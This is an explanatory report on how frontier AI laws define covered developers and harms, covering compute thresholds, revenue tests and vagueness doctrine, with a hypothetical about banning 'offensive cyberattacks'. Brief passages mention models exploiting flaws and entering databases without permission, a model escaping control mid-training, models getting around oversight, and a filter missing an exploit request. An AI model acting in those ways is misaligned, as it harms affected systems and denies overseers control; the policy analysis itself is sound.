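# Legal Definitions in Frontier AI Regulation: Who Is a Frontier Developer and What Is an Offensive Cyberattack

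## What does a legal definition do in a rule on frontier AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that develop them. Its definitions determine which companies have duties and which acts, capabilities or harms trigger those duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024, and they largely agree on the duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that all nine include a risk assessment, steps to reduce the risks and a published safety framework, which is a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks. The disagreement is over how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm makes a catastrophe.

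A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train a general-purpose model on a broad range of data, and people can use it for many different tasks, from writing software to summarising contracts. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Power is much harder to measure than size, but the two usually go together, so statutes tend to identify a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Legislators are worried about power rather than size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

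People who share a policy goal can still disagree about the text of a statute, which attaches consequences to particular facts. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. Much of his objection was to the bill's criteria for which models it covered.

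One act can also contain both goals and duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is generally known by its bill number, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, begins with legislative findings, including that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. That finding creates no duty, but a later section legally requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

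A definitions clause sets out what a statute's key terms mean in that statute. The clause in SB 53 has twelve entries, which build on one another. A large frontier developer is a kind of frontier developer, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model, and a frontier model is a kind of foundation model. The duties come later and use these terms without redefining them, so changing one number in the clause changes who every duty applies to. Minor entries matter too. The entry for "property" includes intangible property, so the loss of a trade secret could count towards the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. Without that entry, a developer could argue that only physical things count.

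### The parts of an enforceable rule

A court or agency can enforce a rule only if the text, or the case law around it, specifies seven things: the people covered; the conduct, capability or harm covered; the mental state required (what the person must have known or intended); the exceptions; the evidence needed to prove a breach; the body that decides; and the penalty. Road traffic law illustrates all seven well because legislators often regulate fast driving twice, with a numerical speed limit and a ban on dangerous driving.

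One English prosecution involved both. The High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Milton* (2006) concerned a police officer who took an unfamiliar car out at night in December 2003 to practise driving at speed. Calculations from the on-board video showed that he averaged 148 to 149 mph on a motorway and reached 91 mph where the limit was 30. Prosecutors charged him with dangerous driving and, in the alternative, with five counts of exceeding the speed limit.

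| Part of the rule | Speed limit | Ban on dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone driving on a road | Anyone driving on a road or in another public place |
| Conduct | Going faster than the number on the sign | Driving far below the level of a competent and careful driver, where the danger would be obvious to such a driver |
| Mental state | None | No intent needed, though what the driver knew of the circumstances can count |
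| Exceptions | Vehicles on police business, where keeping to the limit would hinder it | None for police |
| Evidence | A speed measurement | Speed, road, weather, traffic, any warning to others |
| Who decides | A court, with little left to judge | Magistrates or a jury, who set the standard themselves |
| Penalty | Usually a fine and points on the licence | Up to two years in prison |

The trial judge acquitted the officer of all charges. The High Court overturned the acquittal on dangerous driving, partly because the judge had ignored the lack of any warning to other drivers and had relied on what police witnesses thought of the driving. But Lady Justice Hallett refused the prosecution's request to hold that anyone who drives at twice the limit drives dangerously, because that would make every emergency driver who did so an offender, whatever the road and however much warning the driver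 gave. She sent the case back to the magistrates, who had to weigh speed with everything else. More than two years after the drive, with the speeds on video and undisputed, nobody could yet say whether it had been an offence. The speeding charges show that an exact number in one part of a rule does limited good if another part is vague. They should have been easy to decide, but the rule has an exception for police purposes, and measuring the speed can't settle whether practising one's skills is a police purpose.

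A law on AI has the same seven blanks, and SB 53 fills them in one way. It covers developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and places heavier duties on those whose revenue also exceeds one. It mostly requires disclosure, through a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer's mental state hardly matters, except that a misleading statement about risk is not a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. One exception excludes from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the act by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, the Attorney General brings the case and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

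Evidence is harder to get for a rule on frontier AI than for a speed limit. A patrol officer can measure a driver's speed from the roadside, but the developer holds the records of how much compute went into a model and how the model behaved inside the company.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of "standard". A rule in this sense fixes its content in advance, as a limit of 70 mph does. A standard leaves the content for somebody to judge afterwards, as a ban on "dangerous" driving does. (Economists compare the two by who pays to work out the content, and when.)

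A standard can be too open for a criminal court to apply. In the mid-1990s Montana's basic speed law set no numerical limit. It required drivers to go no faster than was reasonable and proper under the conditions, and listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road. In the Montana Supreme Court case *State v. Stanko* (1998), the appellant had driven a nearly new Camaro at 85 mph on a dry, almost empty road on a Sunday morning. The patrolman thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The judges asked the state's Attorney General how fast a driver in a sound car could go on a clear day in light traffic and be sure of obeying the law. He replied that it depended on the place, the driver's own judgment and ultimately the discretion of an officer, and Montana had about 190 officers on the road.

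The court struck the provision down for two reasons that apply to any penal law. An ordinary person must be able to tell what the law forbids, and a legislature may not leave basic policy for police, judges and juries to decide case by case.

The next day, in a second ruling called *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court upheld a standard against the same man. It left in place two convictions for reckless driving, at 117 and 121 mph over the crests of hills on a narrow road. The reckless-driving statute also specified no speed, but it required willful or wanton disregard for the safety of people or property, and both officers had relied on the hill and the road as well as the speed. This time Stanko argued only that the law was vague as applied to him, which was hard to maintain for someone driving at 117 mph over a blind crest. Two of the seven justices wrote separately to reject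 the suggestion that some speed might be reckless in itself, because the state had never told motorists what that speed was. Standards can evidently survive in penal law, but it helps if they depend on more than a quantity the legislature chose not to specify.

Legislators can combine rules and standards. SB 53 uses a rule, a number of computing operations, to decide who is covered. Its central duty is closer to a standard, because a large developer must describe how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk but chooses its own thresholds for doing so. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this sort of mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

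A proxy is something measurable that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about. Speed is a proxy for danger on the road, and training compute is a proxy for what a model can do. A proxy never fits exactly. It is over-inclusive where it catches cases outside the law's purpose and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. *Tribe v Jones*, a 1961 case that the trade magazine Commercial Motor retold ten years later, illustrates over-inclusion. A man had driven at 45 to 65 mph at 7.20 in the morning on a wide, deserted road with a lower limit, and the court held that this was not dangerous driving. The magazine's example of fog on a motorway illustrates under-inclusion, because a driver well below the 70 mph limit may still be driving dangerously.

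Newsom's veto message makes both complaints about using cost and compute to pick out models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would have applied strict requirements to even basic functions if a large system performed them. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are less contradictory than they sound, since a 30 mph speed limit also misses a careless driver doing 25 outside a school and catches a careful one doing 45 on an empty road. The veto message is weaker on the alternative. Newsom wanted the law to take account of a system's actual risks and where people deploy it, but he did not explain how a developer would know in advance whether such a law applied to it.

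The legislators who passed SB 53 a year later kept a compute threshold but acknowledged its weakness by including a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of the covered models and developers need updating. The criteria for its review summarize fairly well what a good definition has to do. A developer should be able to tell easily, and if possible before training starts, whether the law will cover it, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation. Under the final act, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature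 must vote on them.

### Laws and bills, 2024 to 2026

- June 2024: The European Union enacted its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and then convened a working group, whose report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States according to the law firm note Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
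- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, also effective in January 2027, which is alone among US laws, as Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out, in requiring an independent audit of developers' safety practices.
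- 2026: Members of Congress put forward several federal bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December.

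## Why does "forbid offensive cyberattacks" fail as a rule?

Suppose a legislature enacted the sentence "Frontier labs must not allow offensive cyberattacks" without defining its terms. The sentence supplies two of the seven parts of an enforceable rule, the people and the conduct, and "allow" hints at a third, the mental state. It doesn't specify exceptions, what would prove a breach, who decides, or the penalty. A drafter could add those, but the existing words are a harder problem because each has at least two sensible readings that lead to different results.

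### One exploit and sixteen versions of the rule

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its designers did not intend. In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires a professional tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and the tester asks a model for an exploit against a known flaw in the hospital's mail server. The model writes one that works. The company running the model bans hacking in its terms of use, and its filter blocks most requests for exploits but missed this one. The model was the most capable in the world in the spring, but three competitors have overtaken it by the autumn, when the tester makes the request.

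| Words | Reading on which the event is legal | Reading that bans it |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier labs" | Companies whose models lead at the time | Any company that has trained a leading model |
| "Allow" | Knowingly permit | Fail to prevent |
| "Offensive" | Meant to do harm | Using an attacker's techniques |
| "Cyberattacks" | Breaking into a system without its owner's permission | Breaking in, or making the tools to do so |

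If a start-up downloads another company's model, modifies it and sells access, either company might be the "lab". "Allow" could also mean failing to take reasonable precautions, which lies between the two readings in the table. Unlike a ban on knowingly permitting attacks, this reading doesn't reward a company for ignoring what its users do, and unlike a duty to prevent all attacks, it doesn't make every request the filter misses a breach.

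"Offensive" is awkward because the security industry calls hired break-in testing "offensive security", so the tester would use the same word for work the hospital is paying for as the statute uses for what it bans. Some people use "cyberattack" only for damage and disruption and call the quiet copying of files espionage, while others use it for any intrusion. Existing hacking laws also differ on this distinction.

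Four terms with two readings each give sixteen versions of the rule. The tester's exploit breaks only the version that reads every term broadly. (A court might prefer the broad readings, so this count doesn't predict a ruling.) Now suppose the tester posts the code online and a criminal uses it to break into a different hospital and shut down its computers. That is harmful and unauthorised, so it is an offensive cyberattack on either reading of those words. The company is now in breach of four of the sixteen versions, even though it behaved identically in both cases.

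### What companies and officials do with a vague rule

Vague rules about dual-use goods are older than AI. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) concerned an Illinois village that required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. When the owner of a shop called Flipside asked which of his goods this covered, the village attorney advised him to remove the items in one section of the store "for his protection". He removed water pipes and rolling papers, along with key chains, necklaces, earrings and glove stretchers.

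The shop had over-complied, as people naturally do when they can't tell where the line is and have something to lose. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that laws with uncertain meanings lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would. An AI company can do the same by having its model refuse anything that looks like an exploit. The company would lose a few customers, and the hospital's tester would be left without a tool that attackers may be able to get elsewhere.

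A less cautious company can comply on paper. Under the village's guidelines, a shop needed a licence to sell an ordinary pipe displayed near literature encouraging drug use, but not one displayed well away from it. A retailer could therefore comply by moving the pipes to another shelf and still sell them to the same customers. A developer could similarly add "no offensive cyberattacks" to its terms of use, adopt the narrowest reading of the phrase in its safety framework and leave the model unchanged. The statute contains no measure that a suspicious official could use to prove that nothing had changed.

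Vagueness also lets enforcers choose their targets. The village attorney had drafted the ordinance, yet he, the village president and the police chief gave testimony that showed confusion about which items it covered, and they relied heavily on the "judgment" of police officers. *Incoherent and Indefensible*, McCarl's critique of the American case law on vagueness, describes a worse example. In April 1969 police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested two black men and two white women who were driving to a nightclub. The charge was vagrancy, under an ordinance that listed "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people strolling about without a lawful purpose. The police report added "prowling by auto", which was not in the ordinance. Officers said the car had stopped near a used-car lot with a history of break-ins, but they had found no evidence of a crime. A court sentenced all four to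 ten days in jail, but the Supreme Court reversed the convictions and struck down the ordinance.

Corporations can defend themselves better than four people in a car, but the enforcer has a similar choice. A coding model with millions of users has almost certainly written a working exploit for somebody, so on the broad readings every large developer is in breach and the agency decides which one to pursue. It might choose the most careless company or the one whose executives had criticised the government, and the text would support either choice. The rule mostly burdens cautious companies, since the others have complied on paper.

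### Would an American court strike the rule down?

The US Constitution bars government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have long held that a law can be too vague to meet that requirement. The usual grounds are a lack of fair notice and the risk of arbitrary enforcement. Montana's speed law was struck down on both grounds, and courts often cite *Grayned* for them.

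Yet the Supreme Court upheld the noise ordinance in *Grayned*, though it called the question close. The ordinance, from Rockford, Illinois, banned wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, and Richard Grayned was fined under it after a 1969 demonstration beside a high school. It set no decibel limit, but it applied only next to a school, during school hours, and to deliberate acts that disrupted normal school activity or were about to. The Court contrasted it with a Cincinnati ordinance against groups on the pavement who annoyed passers-by, which it had struck down a year earlier because "annoyance" was completely subjective. "Offensive cyberattacks" is closer to "annoying" than to the school rule, unless a statute supplies a baseline comparable to normal school activity. The permission of a computer's owner could be one.

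A separate line of cases deals with laws that are vague about risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that raised the penalty for illegal gun possession from at most ten years in prison to at least fifteen if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any felony involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under the Court's precedents, judges had to ignore what the offender had actually done and consider the "ordinary case" of the crime. They had to guess how dangerous an ordinary burglary is, for instance, and then decide how much danger was enough. After trying to make sense of the clause in four cases since 2007, the Court struck it down in *Johnson* because it combined these two uncertainties.

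*Johnson* does not generally cast doubt on laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk", because most of them apply to someone's real conduct on a particular occasion. If an AI rule depends on whether a developer created a substantial risk by releasing a given model with given safeguards, a court has some facts to weigh. Under a rule that depends on whether models of that type ordinarily pose a serious risk of cyberattack, the court would have to make both of the guesses that led the Supreme Court to strike down the federal clause.

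The discussion so far concerns laws that can send people to prison, but most rules for frontier developers carry civil penalties. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court set out a looser test for business regulation. Economic rules often have a narrow subject, and companies can read them in advance and ask officials what they mean. Mistakes also have milder consequences under civil penalties than under criminal ones. A mental-state requirement helps too, because a person who must intend the forbidden act is less likely to break the rule by accident. The Court found the words "marketed for use" clear for this reason, since a retailer is unlikely to market a pipe for smoking cannabis unintentionally. But a law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right faces a stricter test. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt, and they fit the one-sentence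 rule on AI poorly because the looser test partly assumes that a company can ask someone what the law means, and the rule provides no one to ask.

Even a civil law can face the strict test. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a definition of "crime of violence" that closely resembled the one in *Johnson*. The government was trying to use the definition to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, and argued for a more lenient test because deportation is a civil matter. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test because deportation is so grave. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, doubted that civil cases should often get a weaker test, and pointed to civil penalties that confiscate homes or take away the licence on which a family's living depends. A fine of up to $1 million, the maximum for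 each violation of SB 53, is modest by comparison for a large developer, but an order to stop selling a model would be a harder case.

A company that challenges a whole law before anybody has enforced it must also show, under *Hoffman Estates*, that the law is vague in every application. Flipside, the company in that case, could not, because it sold roach clips (holders for the end of a cannabis cigarette) that the police chief had never seen anyone use for another purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Johnson v. United States Ruling* (2015) gives the example of a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" sugar prices, which a price of $1,000 a pound would plainly break. *Johnson* rejected the idea that one such clear case is always enough to save a law. The sentence about frontier labs has clear cases too, such as a leading developer whose managers knowingly let staff use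 its model to shut down a hospital. Such cases would help the government defend the sentence but wouldn't guarantee a win.

Courts would therefore seldom strike down a civil rule on AI for vagueness. McCarl reported in 2014 that courts "routinely" reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation, even when it carries criminal penalties. Outside free-speech cases, the Supreme Court had by then struck down criminal laws as vague on their face only four times since the New Deal of the 1930s. Three of those laws concerned vagrancy or loitering, and one concerned abortion. *Johnson* and *Dimaya* came later, but neither concerned business regulation. McCarl also cites a federal appeals court that upheld a rule on military exports because the rule addressed a small group of sophisticated businesspeople, a description that fits frontier developers at least as well.

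The risk would rise if the rule could send individual engineers to prison without any mental-state requirement. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Chicago's ban on loitering by gang members and distinguished it from business regulation on this ground. The risk would also rise if a judge treated publishing exploit code or security research as protected speech. A company that an agency had penalised could still argue that the rule was too vague as applied to its own conduct, and the developer in the mail-server example would have a respectable argument.

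A rule can survive a court challenge and still give companies little guidance. The ordinance that led Flipside to take glove stretchers off its shelves was constitutional. The judges acknowledged a real risk of discriminatory enforcement but left it for a later case. That was sensible for a court, but it doesn't much help a company that has to decide now what its model may write.

### Two promises between Washington and Beijing

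Governments also make cyber agreements with each other, usually with no court to settle what the words mean. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The White House text, which Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces, covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. Its most important limit is that it applied only to theft meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

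The pledge specified who was bound, what they must not do and what they had to know or intend. It also left out most spying, presumably as both sides wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* recalls that James Clapper, the head of US intelligence, had expressed a kind of admiration for China over the theft of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. Spies take such records to learn about another state's employees, so the pledge did not cover that theft. According to emptywheel's blog post *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone* (2015), the United States also stole confidential business information, but not to help its own companies. On that account, the United States had promised not to do something it was already not doing, although the post allows that China might dispute this in some cases.

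Whether the pledge worked is contested. Freedom House (2015) reported in November of that year that security experts expected their work to continue, and the security firm CrowdStrike had already reported new intrusions at American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement. In June 2016 another firm, FireEye, found that the China-based groups it tracked were making far fewer successful break-ins. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and detected break-ins also fall when groups get better at hiding. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the pledge itself to the threat of sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit, and that threat may also explain some of the restraint.

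The purpose test defined a violation, but violations were hard to prove. If a state's hackers copy the designs for a jet engine, the designs may go to the air force, a commercial manufacturer or both, and the break-in looks the same to the victim in each case.

The understandings of 2026 are much looser. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a September summit to set up a channel on AI safety. The White House also said that Donald Trump and Xi would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The shared name doesn't define the technology, and it makes drafting harder because many people use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"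 for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump's phrase was "joint guardrails". On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described two quite different positions on what governments should do together.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most concrete account of what the leaders had settled. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

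"Involved" is as unclear as "allow". An officer who studies each target before approving it is involved, but so is one who approves a hundred targets in a minute, or one who switched the system on last week. It is also unclear whether "military decisions" include a model's choice to break into an enemy's network. Someone accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge could at least say what kind of theft would count. It is difficult to name an act that would clearly break the 2026 understanding, except an attack by a system that no human had started.

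### What a vague goal is good for

Defenders of such language can reply that it was never meant to work as a rule. Two governments that could not agree on a definition of "involved" can agree that machines should not start wars, and saying so in public gives officials on both sides a reason to keep meeting. The 2015 agreement partly supports this argument. Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for the US Congress, lists a high-level dialogue and a promise to promote norms for state behavior in cyberspace alongside the ban on theft. The Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* reports that China then reached a similar agreement with the United Kingdom and that Germany expected to sign one in 2016. But the language that spread was about commercial theft, the most specific part of the deal.

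A better example is the agreement's loosest phrase, "malicious cyber activities". Freedom House noted that this wording allowed American officials to raise politically motivated attacks in the new dialogue, even though the ban on theft did not cover them. The phrase was useful for setting an agenda, but it would have been too loose to work well as a prohibition.

Stated goals can also help courts. In the Rockford case, the U.S. Supreme Court used the preamble of a noise ordinance to decide how much noise was too much. The preamble said the ordinance was meant to protect schools, so the Court concluded that the test was whether noise disrupted normal school activity. In *Hoffman Estates*, it expected the village to narrow its ordinance through administrative regulations. Some lawyers also argue that an open standard can be the better choice for a technology that changes quickly. The case for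 broad wording is strongest where nobody faces a penalty under the vague words themselves and a named body is responsible for writing narrower ones. For the United States and China, the safety channel agreed in September 2026 could become that body. A legislature could put "offensive cyberattacks" in a statute's findings, as California did with its statement about due care, and tell an agency to write the corresponding duties.

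## Whom do current laws and bills count as a frontier developer?

In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act, a forthcoming bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from "frontier labs". Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no threshold for being one. Two weeks later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing regime for "advanced AI models". A coverage clause matters even more in a licensing law than in a disclosure law, because only covered developers need permission to release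 a model.

The enacted laws define a frontier developer more exactly. Nearly all start with training compute, and the American ones add a financial test for the company. The most common compute threshold is 10^26 operations.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" if revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |
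| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, with a lower cost test for distilled models (trained to imitate a frontier model) | Over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as finally amended (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 operations | Extra duties, including an audit, for large frontier developers |
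| Michigan HB 4668 (a bill) | At least $5 million in compute costs for one model | At least $100 million in compute costs for foundation models within 12 months |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None, but the company must place the model on the EU market |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | At least 10^26 operations, a figure set by decree | None for the safety duties |
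| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" and "very large" tiers, by revenue and AI spending |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower than the American and Korean ones, and a model that crosses it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The provider, the act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold misses dangerous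 small models, but it also means that the developer of a small model can't be certain of avoiding the heavier duties.

### How much training reaches the line?

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which is much of the test's appeal. The usual approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

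Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below California's line. With 500 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, or 20% above the line. At 40 trillion tokens, a model crosses California's line at about 417 billion parameters and the EU's at about 42 billion, so both models are far into the EU's systemic-risk category.

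Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should include only the parameters in use, not the total a company advertises. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion at a time would need 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 40 trillion tokens, about half of California's threshold.

After the first long training run, developers fine-tune models on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. SB 53 counts both towards the total. The 400-billion-parameter model is 4 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. If its developer used a tenth of the original compute on reinforcement learning, the total would rise to about 1.06 × 10^26, and the developer would become a frontier developer without training a new model or adding parameters.

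Under SB 53, the two models lead to quite different duties. The table assumes that the developer has no other large models.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Trained the 400-billion model and stopped below 10^26 | None |
| Trained the 500-billion model, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short transparency report on release; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
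| Trained the 500-billion model, revenue over $500 million | All of these, and also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of any risk assessments on internal use; give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

A smaller developer's transparency report has to include things such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company, so the developer can meet the requirement with the model documentation it would publish anyway. Only large developers have to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. In practice, the revenue threshold therefore affects how much the public learns more than the compute threshold does.

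### Who has "trained" a model?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that starts a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. If the definition did not cover intended use, the company could train for months before the law applied to it.

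The definition of a frontier model is drafted less carefully than that of a frontier developer. A frontier model is one that "was trained", in the past tense, with more than 10^26 operations, and the reporting duty covers incidents involving frontier models. If a model escaped its developer's control halfway through its planned training run, after 6 × 10^25 operations, and someone was injured, the company would already be a frontier developer, but the model would still be below the threshold. A court might well read the two definitions together and require a report, but a developer that wanted to keep the incident quiet could argue that the model was not yet a frontier model.

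The model must also be a foundation model, which SB 53 defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system trained only on protein structures would probably not qualify, even if it used ten times the compute.

SB 53 deals fairly well with a start-up that downloads another company's model, modifies it and sells access. When the start-up fine-tunes the 500-billion-parameter model, the result still has more than 10^26 operations behind it, because the count includes the original training run. But whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used". The start-up may have used only 10^22 operations, so the better reading is that the original company is the frontier developer and the start-up isn't. The wording does leave room to argue that the start-up inherits the original compute along with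 the model.

In the same case, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 500-billion-parameter model, that is 4 × 10^25 operations, more than most companies could afford. This rule is easier to apply than California's wording, provided the original developer has disclosed how much compute it used.

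#### Affiliates and universities

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. This definition prevents a large technology company from qualifying for the lighter duties by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. An investor that lacks control is not an affiliate, however large its stake, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue stays below the revenue threshold even if a technology giant is a minority shareholder.

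Affiliates are considered only when calculating revenue. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person" used, so it is less clear how it applies when two sister companies each do part of the training.

The revenue test counts all of a group's sales, not just those from AI. If a bank or a carmaker with more than $500 million in gross revenue trained one model above 10^26 operations, it would immediately be a large frontier developer. So would a university with that much revenue, because SB 53 has no academic exemption. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The EU act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. These exemptions have little effect at present because few universities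 could pay for such a model. They could matter more if a university trained a model jointly with a company, because someone would have to decide which part of the work was academic.

#### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, even if it never releases the model. But several of the law's duties depend on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving outside testers access does not count as deployment. A company that uses a powerful model only to write its own software therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for it.

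Large developers have duties that partly fill this gap. Their safety frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A smaller developer that keeps its model in-house has none of these duties. It only has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow rules on whistleblowers.

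The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on companies that place a model on the European market. According to its recitals, purely internal use generally does not count as placing a model on the market, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals explain an EU law but do not create obligations themselves, so lawyers can argue either way about whether the duties apply to an unreleased frontier model.

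### What do the money tests add?

Legislators use revenue and spending thresholds mainly to avoid burdening small companies. During the drafting of California's SB 53, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York's RAISE Act switched from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold after Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

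Spending and revenue usually go together, but a company can spend heavily on AI before it earns anything. Suppose a company has raised $2 billion from investors and has no product and no revenue. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, including $170 million within the past year on compute for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

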